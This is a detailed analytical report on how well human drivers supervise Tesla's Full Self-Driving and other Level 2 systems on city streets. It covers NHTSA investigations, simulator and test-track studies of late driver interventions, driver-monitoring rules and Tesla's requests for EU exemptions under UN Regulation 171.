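In the Rivian example, a driver approaching a red light at 45 mph had about two seconds to start braking hard once it was too late to brake comfortably. A Rivian driver knows that they have to brake, while an FSD driver expects the car to do it and only learns that something is wrong when it doesn't. The FSD driver then has to use those two seconds to notice that the car isn't slowing, decide that it isn't just braking late, and brake. A cautious driver can brake early every time, but then gets little benefit from a system that stops for lights.

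Some of the cars stopped at the red light first and then drove into the intersection. This may be harder to catch, because the stop looks like proof that the system has recognised the signal. Suppose the car pulls away at 2 m/s², and the nearest lane of cross traffic begins 5 metres ahead. After t seconds the car has covered t² metres and is moving at 2t metres per second. Braking at 8 m/s², it needs another t²/4 metres to stop. The driver must therefore start braking while:

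t² + t²/4 < 5

That gives the driver 2 seconds to react, which is enough for someone watching the light with a foot near the brake. But many people look at their phones while waiting at a red light, and someone who glances down for 2 seconds as the car starts to move looks up too late.

An unexpected swerve across a double yellow line could leave even less time, depending on how close the oncoming traffic is. NHTSA says some lane changes into opposing traffic give the driver little notice or opportunity to intervene. A screen that shows the planned path might help, but only if the driver looks away from the road to see it.

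Only 3 of the 44 incidents that came from complaints were crashes, which gives a hint of how often drivers catch these errors. Some of the other 41 drivers presumably braked or steered in time, and some were probably lucky that nothing was coming. The 11 reports from Tesla cannot be compared with these, because carmakers file such reports only after crashes. Because the counts also leave out supervisors who stop the car at a red light and never complain, neither q nor r can be worked out from them.

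By December 2025 the total had risen from 58 to 80, with 62 complaints, 14 reports from Tesla and 4 media accounts, according to Electrek (2026). That is a 38% increase, although Electrek reports it as 60%. Most of the additions were complaints, and news of an investigation tends to bring in complaints, so the increase is weak evidence that the software was getting worse.

NHTSA sent Tesla a detailed request for data, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), with answers due on 19 January 2026. Tesla asked for more time in January, in February and twice in March, citing first the holidays and later the volume of data. NHTSA (2026) gave it until 13 April for one set of answers. The most recent public step seems to be another partial extension, in NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), dated 20 March. The agency does not appear to have announced a finding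 or a recall since.

### When glare or dust blinds the cameras

NHTSA's other large FSD investigation concerns poor camera visibility. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021, and FSD relies on cameras alone. To compensate, Tesla added degradation detection, software that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated and warn the driver, who might otherwise not notice the problem.

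Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) may not alert drivers in time when visibility is poor. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four crashes, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes of the same kind, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents.

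An alert immediately before impact is nearly useless. It could even make the supervision before a crash look better than it was, because the log would include a warning to the driver.

Low visibility also weakens the case for having a human supervisor, because a second observer helps most when it fails at different times from the first. Low sun shines into the driver's eyes as well as the cameras, and fog hides the car ahead from both. The earlier formula multiplies q by r, but r has to be the share of the system's actual failures that the driver misses, which will be higher in glare than on a clear day. A driver can still realise that they can't see and slow down, which the software in these crashes apparently did not do.

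The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began work on an improved version of the degradation detection the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla had claimed that a new way of processing camera data eliminated the problem with glare.

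The record does not sort these crashes by road type. The fatal one was on an interstate in Arizona, where a Tesla hit a woman who had stopped to help at an earlier accident, so it is not evidence about city driving in particular. The count is probably too low, because limitations in Tesla's data kept the company from consistently identifying crashes with FSD engaged. Outsiders can check little of this. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents in the public file were fully redacted or were Tesla's requests for redaction.

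NHTSA must complete this analysis before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. It appears to still be open, with no recall so far.

### Drowsy drivers and the Fairfield crash

In the late summer of 2025, people examining Tesla's software found messages that suggested switching on FSD when the car detected that the driver was drowsy or drifting out of the lane. Lane-keeping could help a drowsy driver, as with Autosteer on two-lane roads. But FSD needs a driver to supervise it, and the messages would have suggested it to drivers because they were struggling to stay awake.

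Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's defects office, emailed that objection to Tesla. She asked how the feature fitted with manuals that require an attentive driver, and warned that it could encourage overreliance and imply that the car can drive safely unsupervised. She also asked whether the feature was connected with Tesla's statements in August that an update would "reduce the need for driver attention" and bring fewer reminders. Tesla's reply was due by 30 September 2025 but does not seem to be public, and the agency does not appear to have opened a formal investigation of the feature.

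It would be better to tell a drowsy driver to stop and rest, and to use the automation only to reach a safe place to stop. On a highway, that might be the next exit. On a city street, the car would first have to get through several intersections with a drowsy driver supervising, so the case for inviting the driver to switch the system on is weaker.

Shortly before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, where officers were dealing with an earlier fatal crash, and hit a parked patrol car from behind. Dashcam video from the California Highway Patrol shows the Tesla passing cones, flares and flashing lights as it approached. The two officers in the patrol car were seriously injured and later released from the hospital, according to NDTV's *Sleeping Driver Using Tesla's Self-Driving Mode Crashes Into Police Car* (2026).

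The rest of the account depends on the driver, a 22-year-old who told officers that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. NDTV's headline presents this as fact, but the Highway Patrol's post describes it as his claim. Digital Trends reported that investigators had not independently confirmed that FSD was active at the moment of impact, and that the Highway Patrol had not released the car's model or software version. A driver who has just hit a police car has an obvious reason to blame the automation, although admitting that he was asleep also reflects badly on him.

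The car's logs could resolve most of the uncertainty. If FSD was off, the crash is an ordinary case of falling asleep at the wheel. If it was on, the driver may have dozed off only seconds before the impact, too late for any reminder to help. He may instead have slept through the reminders, but then the car should already have been slowing down. Or the camera may have failed to recognise that his eyes were closed. That would be the most serious finding, because the system no longer routinely checks for hands on the wheel. In any of these three cases, FSD would also have driven through a closure towards a stationary emergency vehicle. Both situations are on the list that Tesla gave California in 2020.

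The Fairfield crash happened on a highway, but an earlier one, in June 2024, happened on a street in Fullerton, California. A Tesla hit a police car parked at the scene of a separate fatal crash, and the officer moved out of the way in time. The Tesla driver said he had been using his phone with the car in "self-drive" mode. According to Digital Trends, police did not confirm whether Autopilot or FSD was on, so here too the claim about automation comes from the driver, who had the most to gain from it.

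Federal crash records don't yet resolve such questions. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) identified three more fatal crashes in NHTSA filings in which Tesla's automation was reportedly engaged. The filings are redacted and group Autopilot and FSD together, so these crashes cannot be counted as failures of the city-street system.

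## Experiments on whether watching drivers intervene in time

Unlike complaints and crash reports, experiments can show what share of a system's failures drivers miss, because researchers cause each failure and count how many drivers catch it. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman treats whether drivers can intervene in time as the central question, since a Level 2 system is safe only if its supervisor can intervene effectively when needed. Staging failures in real traffic would be unethical, so the experiments take place in simulators or on closed tracks, which are less realistic.

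### Five commutes through a simulated city

Two Munich studies, published in *Human Factors* in 2026, approximate commuting with a city-street system. In total, 45 participants each made five simulated 25-minute city commutes with a Level 2 system driving. The system monitored their gaze, using thresholds common in current cars. On the last drive, it failed at a construction barrier without alerting the driver, who had to notice and act.

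The two studies differed in what the participants had experienced by then. In one, they had gone at least 100 minutes without a takeover request because the system had never reached a limit. In the other, the system reached and announced five limits per drive, an average of one every five minutes.

| | No earlier limits (22 drivers) | Five announced limits per drive (23 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Reacted only after passing the speed sign | 86% | 65% |
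| Of those, came within 1.5 seconds of a collision | 42% | 27% |
| Crashed | 2 | 1 |

The percentages correspond to 19 late reactions and 8 close calls in the first study, and 15 late reactions and 4 close calls in the second. If no driver who reacted early had a close call, 36% of all drivers in the first study had one, compared with 17% in the second. At 50 km/h, a car covers 21 metres in 1.5 seconds and needs 12 metres to stop under hard braking, so these drivers had a little over half a second to spare.

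A driver who reacts after the sign may still have been watching the road. Drivers who expect the car to slow down have a reason to wait and see whether it does, as at a red light with Full Self-Driving.

The participants had their eyes off the road for about 20% of the time, and that share stayed stable over the drives, so they did not look away more as they got used to the system. Still, 20% is five minutes of every commute. It is also an average of 6 seconds in every 30, well below Euro NCAP's cumulative limit of 10, so a driver could look away that much for the whole commute without getting a reminder, as long as no single glance was too long. Stable gaze is also weak evidence about trust, because a driver can look at the road as much on the fifth day as on the first and still be slower to believe that the car is about to make a mistake.

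The difference between the two studies is the most interesting result but also the least certain. With groups this small, a gap as large as 86% against 65% would appear by chance about one time in six, and the gap in close calls about one time in five (by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts). There were too few crashes to compare. The studies were also run separately, without randomly assigning drivers to the two conditions, so some of the gap could come from differences in who took part.

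If the effect is real, it has at least two possible explanations. Frequent takeovers may keep drivers alert, as ISO suggests. They may also teach drivers that this car has trouble with certain situations, and drivers could easily guess that roadworks are one of them. Frequent takeovers could also have had the opposite effect, because someone who has answered 20 or more takeover requests might learn to wait for the next one. The results show no sign of that, though 23 people are too few to rule it out.

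The result is awkward for carmakers because, as they improve a system and remove its limits one by one, they move drivers from the conditions of the second study towards those of the first. They could add unnecessary takeover requests to keep drivers in practice, but drivers would have to take over a moving car in traffic each time, and those who realised that the requests were pointless might start to ignore them.

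These figures also give rough values for r, the share of a city system's failures that its driver misses. If only crashes count as misses, r is 9% without earlier limits and 4% with them. If every close call also counts, r is 36% without earlier limits and 17% with them. Across the two studies, 3 of 45 drivers crashed, and the true rate for similar drivers could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 18%.

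All of these values are for one kind of failure, involving a barrier. A barrier is large, stationary and obviously something to avoid, and it is harder to notice that the car has chosen the wrong lane for a turn. The five drives also total only about two hours, whereas an owner may go months before the first serious failure. The simulator's effect is harder to judge. Participants can't get hurt, which may make them careless, but they also know that someone is studying their driving and may expect something to happen.

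### Drivers who saw the obstacle and still hit it

Gaze monitoring is meant to ensure that drivers see a hazard. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) tested what happens when they do see it. In three test-track experiments, 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable system for 30 minutes before the car ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary object. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor et al., 2021) used video of 76 of these drivers to time what each of them did.

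The track, near Gothenburg in Sweden, was built like a rural road. A safety driver in the back seat of a Volvo XC90 simulated the automation, following a robot-controlled car at up to 70 km/h with no other traffic. The object, either a garbage bag or an inflatable car, first came into view over a crest about 11 seconds ahead. The car in front then hid it until about 3 seconds before impact, when about 60 metres remained. The test car did not brake or warn the driver.

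All 76 drivers had received instructions on the system's limits, most of them in classroom training, and the examples included objects in the lane. They also received attention reminders during the drive if they looked away too long or too often. Even so, 21 hit the object.

| Drivers who crashed | Inflatable car | Garbage bag | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required to keep their hands on the wheel | 5 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 9 of 30 (30%) |
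| Not required to | 3 of 15 | 9 of 31 | 12 of 46 (26%) |

All but one of the participants had their eyes on the road for the last two seconds, so these drivers would have passed a gaze check as they hit the object. Those in the first row would mostly have passed a hands-on check too. But about a third of the 21 drivers never touched the wheel, and only about half began to steer.

The hands-on requirement made no significant difference to when drivers started to steer either. Drivers who had to hold the wheel started a median of 1.31 seconds before reaching the object, and the others 1.58 seconds before. With 30 drivers in one group and 46 in the other, a moderate benefit is still possible, because the crash counts are compatible with anything from a drop of about 17 percentage points in the crash rate to a rise of about 25.

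Crashing was much more closely linked to trust. After the drive, participants rated how far they had trusted the automation to handle the object. Of the 46 with high trust, 21 crashed. None of the 26 with low trust or the 4 in between did. The high-trust drivers also started to steer about 0.8 seconds later. According to an earlier analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues cite, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act, despite the training. George McGee described a similar expectation about the parked Tahoe at Key Largo.

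Drivers rated their trust after the event, so a driver who had just hit a balloon car may have remembered trusting the system more than he had. Pipkorn and colleagues accept this and treat the link with trust only as an association. Still, trust fits the rest of the evidence better than a failure to see the object, because the median driver showed visible surprise more than 7 seconds before reaching it.

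#### Why a driver might look and wait

Pipkorn and colleagues attribute the delay to what drivers expect to see. As a car approaches an object, the object's image on the driver's retina grows slowly at first and then very fast. People driving by hand brake when the image grows faster than expected, but those who expect the car to brake let it grow more before reacting, because the early part of an approach looks the same whether or not the car is about to slow down.

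Simple geometry gives a sense of how much time this uses up. For an object of width w at distance d, approached at speed v, the visual angle grows at roughly:

growth rate = w × v / d²

Suppose a driver reacts once an object appears to grow as fast as a car 1.8 metres wide does from 60 metres away. A bag 0.6 metres wide doesn't appear to grow that fast until it is about 35 metres away. At 70 km/h, that is 1.8 seconds from impact, and hard braking needs most of the distance, so the driver has only about 0.6 seconds to respond. A pedestrian seen from the front is about as narrow as the bag.

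The track data support this only in part. Drivers showed surprise about 2 seconds earlier for the car than for the bag, but they did not put their hands on the wheel or steer significantly earlier.

Just holding the wheel may not help, because the link between eyes and hands still weakens while the car steers. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* cites an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which drivers with automatic steering looked further ahead than drivers steering by hand, but were less stable when they took over to avoid an obstacle. Shared steering might restore the link if drivers use it.

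Keeping hands on the wheel probably helps more when the car steers wrongly than when it fails to avoid an obstacle straight ahead. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a 2017 track study by Llaneras, Cannon and Green in which drivers who ignored visual reminders had to put their hands back on the wheel. With this rule, more drivers responded successfully when the car drifted out of its lane without warning. A driver holding the wheel can feel a wrong turn begin and may resist it by reflex. When the car heads toward an obstacle, the driver feels no change in the wheel because the car keeps going as before.

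An analysis by Tivesten and colleagues (2019), which Pipkorn and colleagues summarise, also linked crashing with three behaviours earlier in the trip: paying little attention to the road ahead, fixing the gaze too narrowly on it, and responding slowly to reminders. About 70% of those who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead during the half hour before the event. That is a point in favour of cumulative gaze limits, even though a check at the moment of the crash would have passed nearly everyone. It may also be worth having the car react to slow responses, which are easy to record.

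When researchers later staged the same event with an automated system that issued a takeover request beforehand, nobody crashed. Such a warning helps only when the system reaches one of its limits, because a system failure brings no request.

The 28% crash rate can't be assumed to hold on city streets, because the test track was a rural road with one car ahead and one object to avoid, and that object was harder to see in time than most barriers. But vehicles on city streets constantly block the view of the driver behind them, often hiding a person crossing. Drivers' expectation that the car will handle the hazard seems likely to carry over, because it depends on how well the system has been working, not on the type of road.

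### Do free hands make supervision worse?

A hands-on rule did little on the track, so perhaps cars could monitor drivers' eyes instead and let them take their hands off the wheel. The German car industry association, the VDA, commissioned a large project on this question, documented in fka's *Level 2 hands-off* (2023). fka, an engineering company in Aachen, carried out the project with university researchers from Aachen and Munich between August 2021 and November 2022. Germany did not allow hands-free supervision at the time, although American buyers could already get it.

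The project combined a field test in the Munich area, four driving-simulator studies in Germany and the United States, and an online survey of experienced users. It mainly compared hands-on systems, which monitor the driver's hands, with hands-free systems that monitor the driver's gaze. fka concluded that hands-free drivers paid at least as much attention to the road as hands-on drivers and took no longer to intervene when the system reached its limits. Misuse did not increase as long as the car monitored gaze, and confusion about the driver's role did not increase as long as drivers had received information about that role beforehand.

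This agrees with the track results, and it seems plausible that a camera on the eyes is more useful than a torque sensor on the wheel. But the hands-free drivers also had a better monitor, so the project shows that gaze monitoring can make up for letting go of the wheel. It doesn't show that letting go does no harm. A fairer test for a buyer would compare hands-free and hands-on driving, both with gaze monitoring. Several city systems already require both gaze monitoring and hands on the wheel.

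The standard of comparison is also low. Hands-free supervision being about as good as the existing hands-on kind doesn't mean that either is good, and the hands-on kind includes the systems behind the Autopilot crashes. The sponsor, the VDA, also had an obvious interest in the answer. Its experts proposed the project's five research questions, and the findings went to a working group on driver-assistance rules in January 2023. The work is unusually thorough and shouldn't be dismissed for these reasons, but independent confirmation would be useful.

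It offers rather little for city streets. Its five conclusions concern hands-free driving within a defined ODD, and none deals with intersections, cyclists or pedestrians. The finding that drivers take no longer to get their hands back on the wheel may well hold in town, since the movement is the same, but if it doesn't, drivers have less time to spare on a street. The conclusion that drivers who misunderstand the car's signals may fail to intervene successfully probably matters more in town than on a highway, because there are more situations to misunderstand.

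### What a month of reminders teaches

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show what happens once drivers know the reminders well. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), a preprint from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, followed 14 people who had never used partial automation. After 90 minutes of training, each had a 2020 Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot for a month. Cameras recorded their faces, their hands and the road.

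The cars checked only for torque on the wheel, and the software predated the 2023 recall. The first reminder was a silent flashing message on the screen. If the driver did nothing for about 15 seconds, it usually escalated to a tone, and eventually the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Over 12,161 miles on Autopilot, the researchers recorded 3,858 reminders, of which 98% ended at the first stage.

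| Estimated per 1,000 miles on Autopilot | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders that ended at the first stage | 262 | 284 | 328 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated | 4.2 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

Drivers got more reminders as the weeks passed but let fewer of them escalate. They had learned how long they could ignore the reminders before they became unpleasant. Between the first week and the fourth, the share of time around first-stage reminders that drivers spent with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. The share spent looking away from both the road and the screen rose by 9 points, as did the share spent on things like phones and food. Drivers put a hand back on the wheel no faster than before, taking about 2.8 seconds, but they took their hands off again about a second sooner after the reminder stopped.

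Mueller and colleagues see this partly as good news, because it shows that a car can change what its driver does. That is true, but drivers adapt to whatever the car measures. These drivers learned to trigger a torque sensor, sometimes with a knee. In 14% of the reminders, they turned a scroll wheel on the steering wheel, which Autopilot counted as proof of engagement.

The lockouts are better evidence for strictness. They fell from 9 in the first week to 4, 2 and 1 in the following weeks, and Mueller and colleagues conclude that losing the system for the rest of the trip is an effective deterrent. This evidence is only somewhat stronger than the informal conversations that the plaintiffs' expert had to rely on in the Key Largo case. Only four people were ever locked out, and one of them accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the decline may largely reflect that driver's behavior. There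 was also no comparison group without lockouts, so drivers might have improved anyway.

Drivers looked at the road, mirrors and windows 77% of the time before a first-stage reminder, but only 56% of the time during it, because they looked at the screen to read it. In about half of these cases the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel, so the reminder often distracted people who were complying with the car's rules. The average reminder lasted about 3 seconds, long enough to travel 43 metres at 50 km/h. This rarely matters on an open highway, but on a street full of parked cars, a sound or vibration would be a much safer first reminder because drivers would not have to read it.

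The month-long trend seems to conflict with the Munich studies, where the time drivers spent looking away stayed flat. Three differences may explain this. The Munich system watched drivers' eyes, so looking away had consequences, whereas Autopilot at that time could not tell where drivers were looking. The Munich drivers also had only two hours to learn. Finally, the Tesla figures cover only the moments around a reminder. A study of several months with gaze monitoring on real city streets would settle much of this, but there doesn't seem to be one.

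The Tesla counts combine every road on which people used Autopilot, so they don't show city streets separately. The habit of learning how long one can look away before a reminder should transfer easily to city streets, because drivers are learning the car's limits rather than the road's. A driver who knows that a reminder comes after 5 seconds of looking away can read a message in 4-second glances, and at 50 km/h the car travels 56 metres during each one.

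Mueller and colleagues suggest that reminders should start earlier and escalate faster, and that a car might become stricter with a driver who keeps disengaging, though they say this needs testing. Adapting to the driver looks more promising for city driving, because a shorter limit for everyone would also trigger reminders for drivers checking a side street. An adaptive limit would mostly affect drivers who keep disengaging, like the one with 12 lockouts.

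### Google's case for removing the supervisor

Google reached a more drastic conclusion before most of these experiments. In 2012, it let employees from outside its self-driving project use the software on highways. They agreed to watch the road the whole time and be ready to take over. Video from inside the cars showed that some of them stopped watching once they trusted the system. In the example Google later made public, a driver travelling at 65 mph (105 km/h) turned round to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone.

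Google gave up on a supervised product and set out to build cars that need no driver, the work that became Waymo. Its reasoning was close to Bainbridge's argument that improving a supervised system makes the person supervising it a less reliable safeguard. A company that removes the driver can no longer rely on someone else to catch its mistakes.

Google's trial is only anecdotal evidence. Google did not publish crash rates or say how often its employees looked away, all the driving was on highways, and there was nothing to compare the results with. *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, a study of people driving on real roads, raises this last objection to videos of drivers asleep in automated cars, pointing out that the same people might have dozed off while driving by hand and then left the road. The study had a strong comparison condition, and its results suggest that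 automation may cause less fatigue than such videos imply. This does not extend to distraction, since an increase in other activities is one of the most commonly reported effects of automation.

The trial also tested whether drivers would keep a promise to pay attention, years before the current gaze limits existed. A modern camera would very probably have warned the man looking for his laptop. It would have helped less with the drivers on the Swedish track, who were watching the road and waiting for the car to act, and Google's argument has held up best on this point.

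The strongest argument for keeping a human supervisor is that drivers still prevent many crashes. In the Munich study without earlier limits, 20 of 22 drivers avoided the barrier that the system had failed to handle. On the track, 55 of 76 avoided the object. If the car would otherwise have crashed every time, the supervisor reduced the number of crashes by a factor of 11 in the simulator and by about 3.6 on the track. A carmaker that removes the supervisor has to make its system fail less often by at least the same factor to avoid increasing crashes, and until it does, keeping even a distracted supervisor is safer.

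That factor is likely to shrink as failures become rarer and drivers expect them less. At some point the supervisor adds so little that removing the role would lose almost nothing, and it would spare people a job they do badly. Nobody has measured where that point lies. Google could also wait for it because it had years of funding and no cars to sell in the meantime, and driverless cars can start in a few well-tested districts. A company that sells cars to people who drive everywhere has neither advantage, and the owners of its existing Level 2 cars will go on supervising them regardless.

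## The European rules and the approval of Tesla's city-street system

In the United States, a carmaker can sell a Level 2 system without approval, and NHTSA acts only if it finds a defect. In the European Union, an authority in a member state has to approve the system first. A Level 2 system normally qualifies by meeting UN Regulation No 171. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, conflicted with several of the regulation's rules, so Tesla asked for exemptions. The most important ones would let drivers do less on city streets.

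### What the UN rules require on each kind of road

UNECE defines a highway as a road that is closed to pedestrians and cyclists and has a physical separation between the two directions of traffic. Every other road, whether a country lane or a shopping street, is a "non-highway".

The original 2024 text requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel on both kinds of road. Above 10 km/h, the car must show a hands-on request once the driver's hands have been off the wheel for 5 seconds, or 10 seconds if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road. If the hands stay off, the car must add a sound or vibration within another 10 seconds, then begin to stop within 10 seconds of that. A driver who watches the road but never touches the wheel could therefore travel for 30 seconds, or about 420 metres at 50 km/h, before the car must begin to stop, compared with 18 seconds for a driver who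 looks away.

Off the highway, the car must meet extra requirements to protect other people. Where people walk or cycle, it may change lanes only if it can avoid putting them at risk. On a road where nothing physically separates the two directions of traffic, it must have a way to ensure it never changes into a lane meant for oncoming traffic.

UNECE defines a manoeuvre as any move that takes the car out of its lane or direction of travel, including turns as well as lane changes. The driver can command a manoeuvre or confirm one that the car proposes. A system-initiated manoeuvre is one that the car starts by itself, and the car should notify the driver at least 3 seconds beforehand where possible.

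The car may not begin any of the three kinds of manoeuvre while it is warning the driver about inattention or detects that the driver is disengaged. UNECE counts drivers as visually disengaged when their gaze leaves the areas relevant to driving, although the eyes-on request may come up to 5 seconds later. So on a plain reading, a car can't begin a turn while its driver glances at a phone, even for one second. If the camera temporarily can't tell where the driver is looking, the car has to stay in its lane.

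But this protection has gaps. A car that drives straight across an intersection changes neither lane nor direction, so it isn't making a manoeuvre by UNECE's definition, and the driver's inattention doesn't stop it from going. After looking away, a driver can also count as attentive again by looking back for only 0.2 seconds, the same threshold that allowed the San Antonio driver to keep resetting the timer in his Ford. UNECE requires carmakers to respond to repeated short looks away but lets them choose the method.

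The European rules require only a mild lockout. At a minimum, after the car has begun more than one emergency stop for an unresponsive driver, it must not let the driver reactivate the system until the next time the car is started. Tesla's one-week suspensions in the United States are much harsher.

UNECE also accepts that a car may not be able to follow every country's traffic rules during manoeuvres, and says that the driver's continued involvement "is deemed to compensate for this". In the Munich studies, most drivers reacted late when the car failed without warning, which suggests that relying on the driver in this way is optimistic.

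### How UNECE has extended the rules

The original text took effect on 22 September 2024, with its sections on hands-free driving and system-initiated manoeuvres left blank and marked "Reserved". A first supplement took effect in June 2025, and two series of amendments made larger changes.

The 01 series, which GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) lists as adopted, lets cars begin manoeuvres by themselves and skip hands-on requests. UNECE's *Proposal for the new 01 series of amendments* (2024) acknowledges in its introduction that data were available from only a limited number of vehicles on the market, and says the rules will need continuous review. A supplement to the series helps approval authorities share information about incidents, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171*.

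UNECE's member countries adopted the 02 series of amendments in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. The 02 series covers manoeuvres that the system initiates on roads other than highways and during hands-free driving, which implies that the 01 series allowed neither. It also tightens driver monitoring. Countries normally have six months to object to an amendment, so the 02 series probably won't apply before 2027.

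Some countries were uneasy with this pace. At a working-party meeting in January 2026, China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). The chair of the drafting group replied that each version added new uses and was not meant to fix safety problems in the previous one. That doesn't really answer the question, because data on the old uses would be the best guide to whether the new ones are wise. Norway's representative welcomed the stricter monitoring but worried that hands-free driving and system-initiated manoeuvres would bring these systems too close to ones that drive without a supervisor.

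Another draft would let cars travel at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads without asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). A proposed definition of these roads requires at least two lanes, a speed limit of at least 80 km/h, a physical separation, and no intersections or crossings at road level. US 441, where the Delray Beach crash happened, would not qualify because side roads join it. It is unclear whether UNECE has adopted this draft.

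### Tesla's five requests

Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation lets an authority approve new technology that conflicts with existing rules if the manufacturer shows that it is at least as safe. The approval is provisional at first and applies only in the country that grants it, although other countries can recognise it. Approval for the whole EU requires a decision by the European Commission, with a vote by the member states.

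Tesla published its case in *Article 39*, an online collection of its safety data. The company asked for exemptions from the 01 series, the version of the rules that applied at the time.

| Request | What Tesla wanted the car to be able to do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Begin manoeuvres by itself on highways without asking for hands on the wheel |
| 2 | Do the same on all other roads |
| 3 | Begin a manoeuvre whatever the driver's detected state, even during an inattention warning |
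| 4 | Exceed the normal limit on sideways acceleration, 3 m/s² |
| 5 | Exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases, to match the traffic |

The first two depend on the camera being able to monitor the driver. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reported that American owners have defeated that camera with sunglasses, doll heads and photographs of themselves.

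One of Tesla's general arguments is that rules written for predictable, rule-based software don't fit FSD, a neural network trained to imitate good human driving. This may be true of some limits on how the car moves, but it is a poor reason to drop hands-on requests, since a car can prompt its driver to hold the wheel regardless of how it plans its path.

The second request matters most for city streets. The track studies suggested that hands on the wheel help most when the car steers wrongly, and a turn into the wrong lane is a steering error. Hands-free driving with system-initiated manoeuvres therefore lets drivers take their hands off the wheel in a situation where keeping them on would probably help.

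The fifth request also leaves the driver less time. In the earlier example of a pedestrian stepping out on a city street, driving at 60 km/h instead of 50 cuts the driver's slack from about 0.6 seconds to less than 0.2. Tesla examined 708 European samples in which the car exceeded the limit and found that in 98% of the high-speed cases it went no faster than the median speed of surrounding traffic. Keeping up with traffic is reasonable on a highway, where differences in speed cause conflicts, but it doesn't make the pedestrian any safer.

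### Should a driver who looks away stop the car from turning?

Tesla's third request removes the rule that blocks manoeuvres when the driver is inattentive. There is a practical case for this, because a car at the front of a turn-only lane can't wait for its driver to look up without blocking the traffic behind it, as a car on a highway can before changing lanes. A driver might also look away halfway through a manoeuvre, when stopping could be the most dangerous option.

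Tesla's evidence, though, is about lane changes. FSD made 513 million of them in North America. The car gave the driver a monitoring warning in the 7 seconds before 2.5% of these lane changes, and for 0.6% the warning was an eyes-on request. Tesla concludes that drivers are highly attentive when the car begins a manoeuvre.

The figure depends on how strict the monitor was. A driver who looks at a phone for slightly less than the permitted time gets no warning, so a more lenient monitor would make the same drivers look more attentive. Tesla used its North American monitoring for this count, and the European version is stricter. A count of how often drivers were looking away just as the car began to move would be more informative, because that is what the UN rule is about.

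Even 2.5% comes to about 13 million lane changes, and someone whose car changes lanes 20 times a day would have one with a recent warning every other day. But if warnings are this rare, a rule that only blocked lane changes during warnings would cause little inconvenience, so the statistic is a better argument for keeping that part of the rule than for dropping it. A sensible compromise would block optional lane changes and let the car finish turns that it can't safely postpone.

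Tesla also reports that in more than 90% of lane changes in its European test cars, the driver made at least one relevant check, such as looking at a mirror, a window or the screen. These were trained test drivers, so the figure is weak evidence of how an ordinary owner would behave after six months.

### What the crash figures measure

Tesla compares FSD with people driving other Teslas by hand, and expresses each result as a rate ratio:

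rate ratio = (events with FSD ÷ miles with FSD) / (events by hand ÷ miles by hand)

A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 0.31 means the rate was 69% lower with FSD. For example, on American main roads, automatic emergency braking activated 6,930 times in 201 million miles with FSD, or 34 times per million miles. In Teslas driven by hand, it activated 441,939 times in 2.5 billion miles, or 176 times per million. The ratio is about 0.2, so the rate was about 80% lower with FSD.

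The table compares FSD with hand-driven Teslas that have active safety features such as emergency braking. The European column comes from Tesla's test fleet.

| Road | Major collisions, North America | Emergency braking, North America | Emergency braking, Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arterial (main through road) | 69% lower | 80% lower | 97% lower |
| Urban collector (busy street within a town) | 50% lower | 81% lower | 70% lower |
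| Local access (residential or service road) | 40% lower | 84% lower | 4% higher, not significant |

FSD's major collision rates on these roads were 71% to 90% lower than those of older Teslas without active safety features, but much of that difference may come from the safety features rather than from FSD.

FSD's advantage in major collisions shrinks as the roads get more like city streets. FSD may be weaker where cyclists, parked cars and side roads are common. People driving by hand may also have fewer serious crashes on slow residential roads, which would leave less room for improvement, or drivers may use FSD differently there.

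Emergency braking shows the opposite trend in North America, with the largest advantage on local roads. If fewer activations meant proportionally fewer crashes, the two columns would show the same trend. One possible reason they don't is that emergency braking and FSD both rely on the car's cameras. When both miss an object, the car can hit it without recording an activation. FSD may also brake early enough in ordinary traffic to make many activations unnecessary. Emergency braking activations therefore seem a doubtful substitute for crash counts on local roads.

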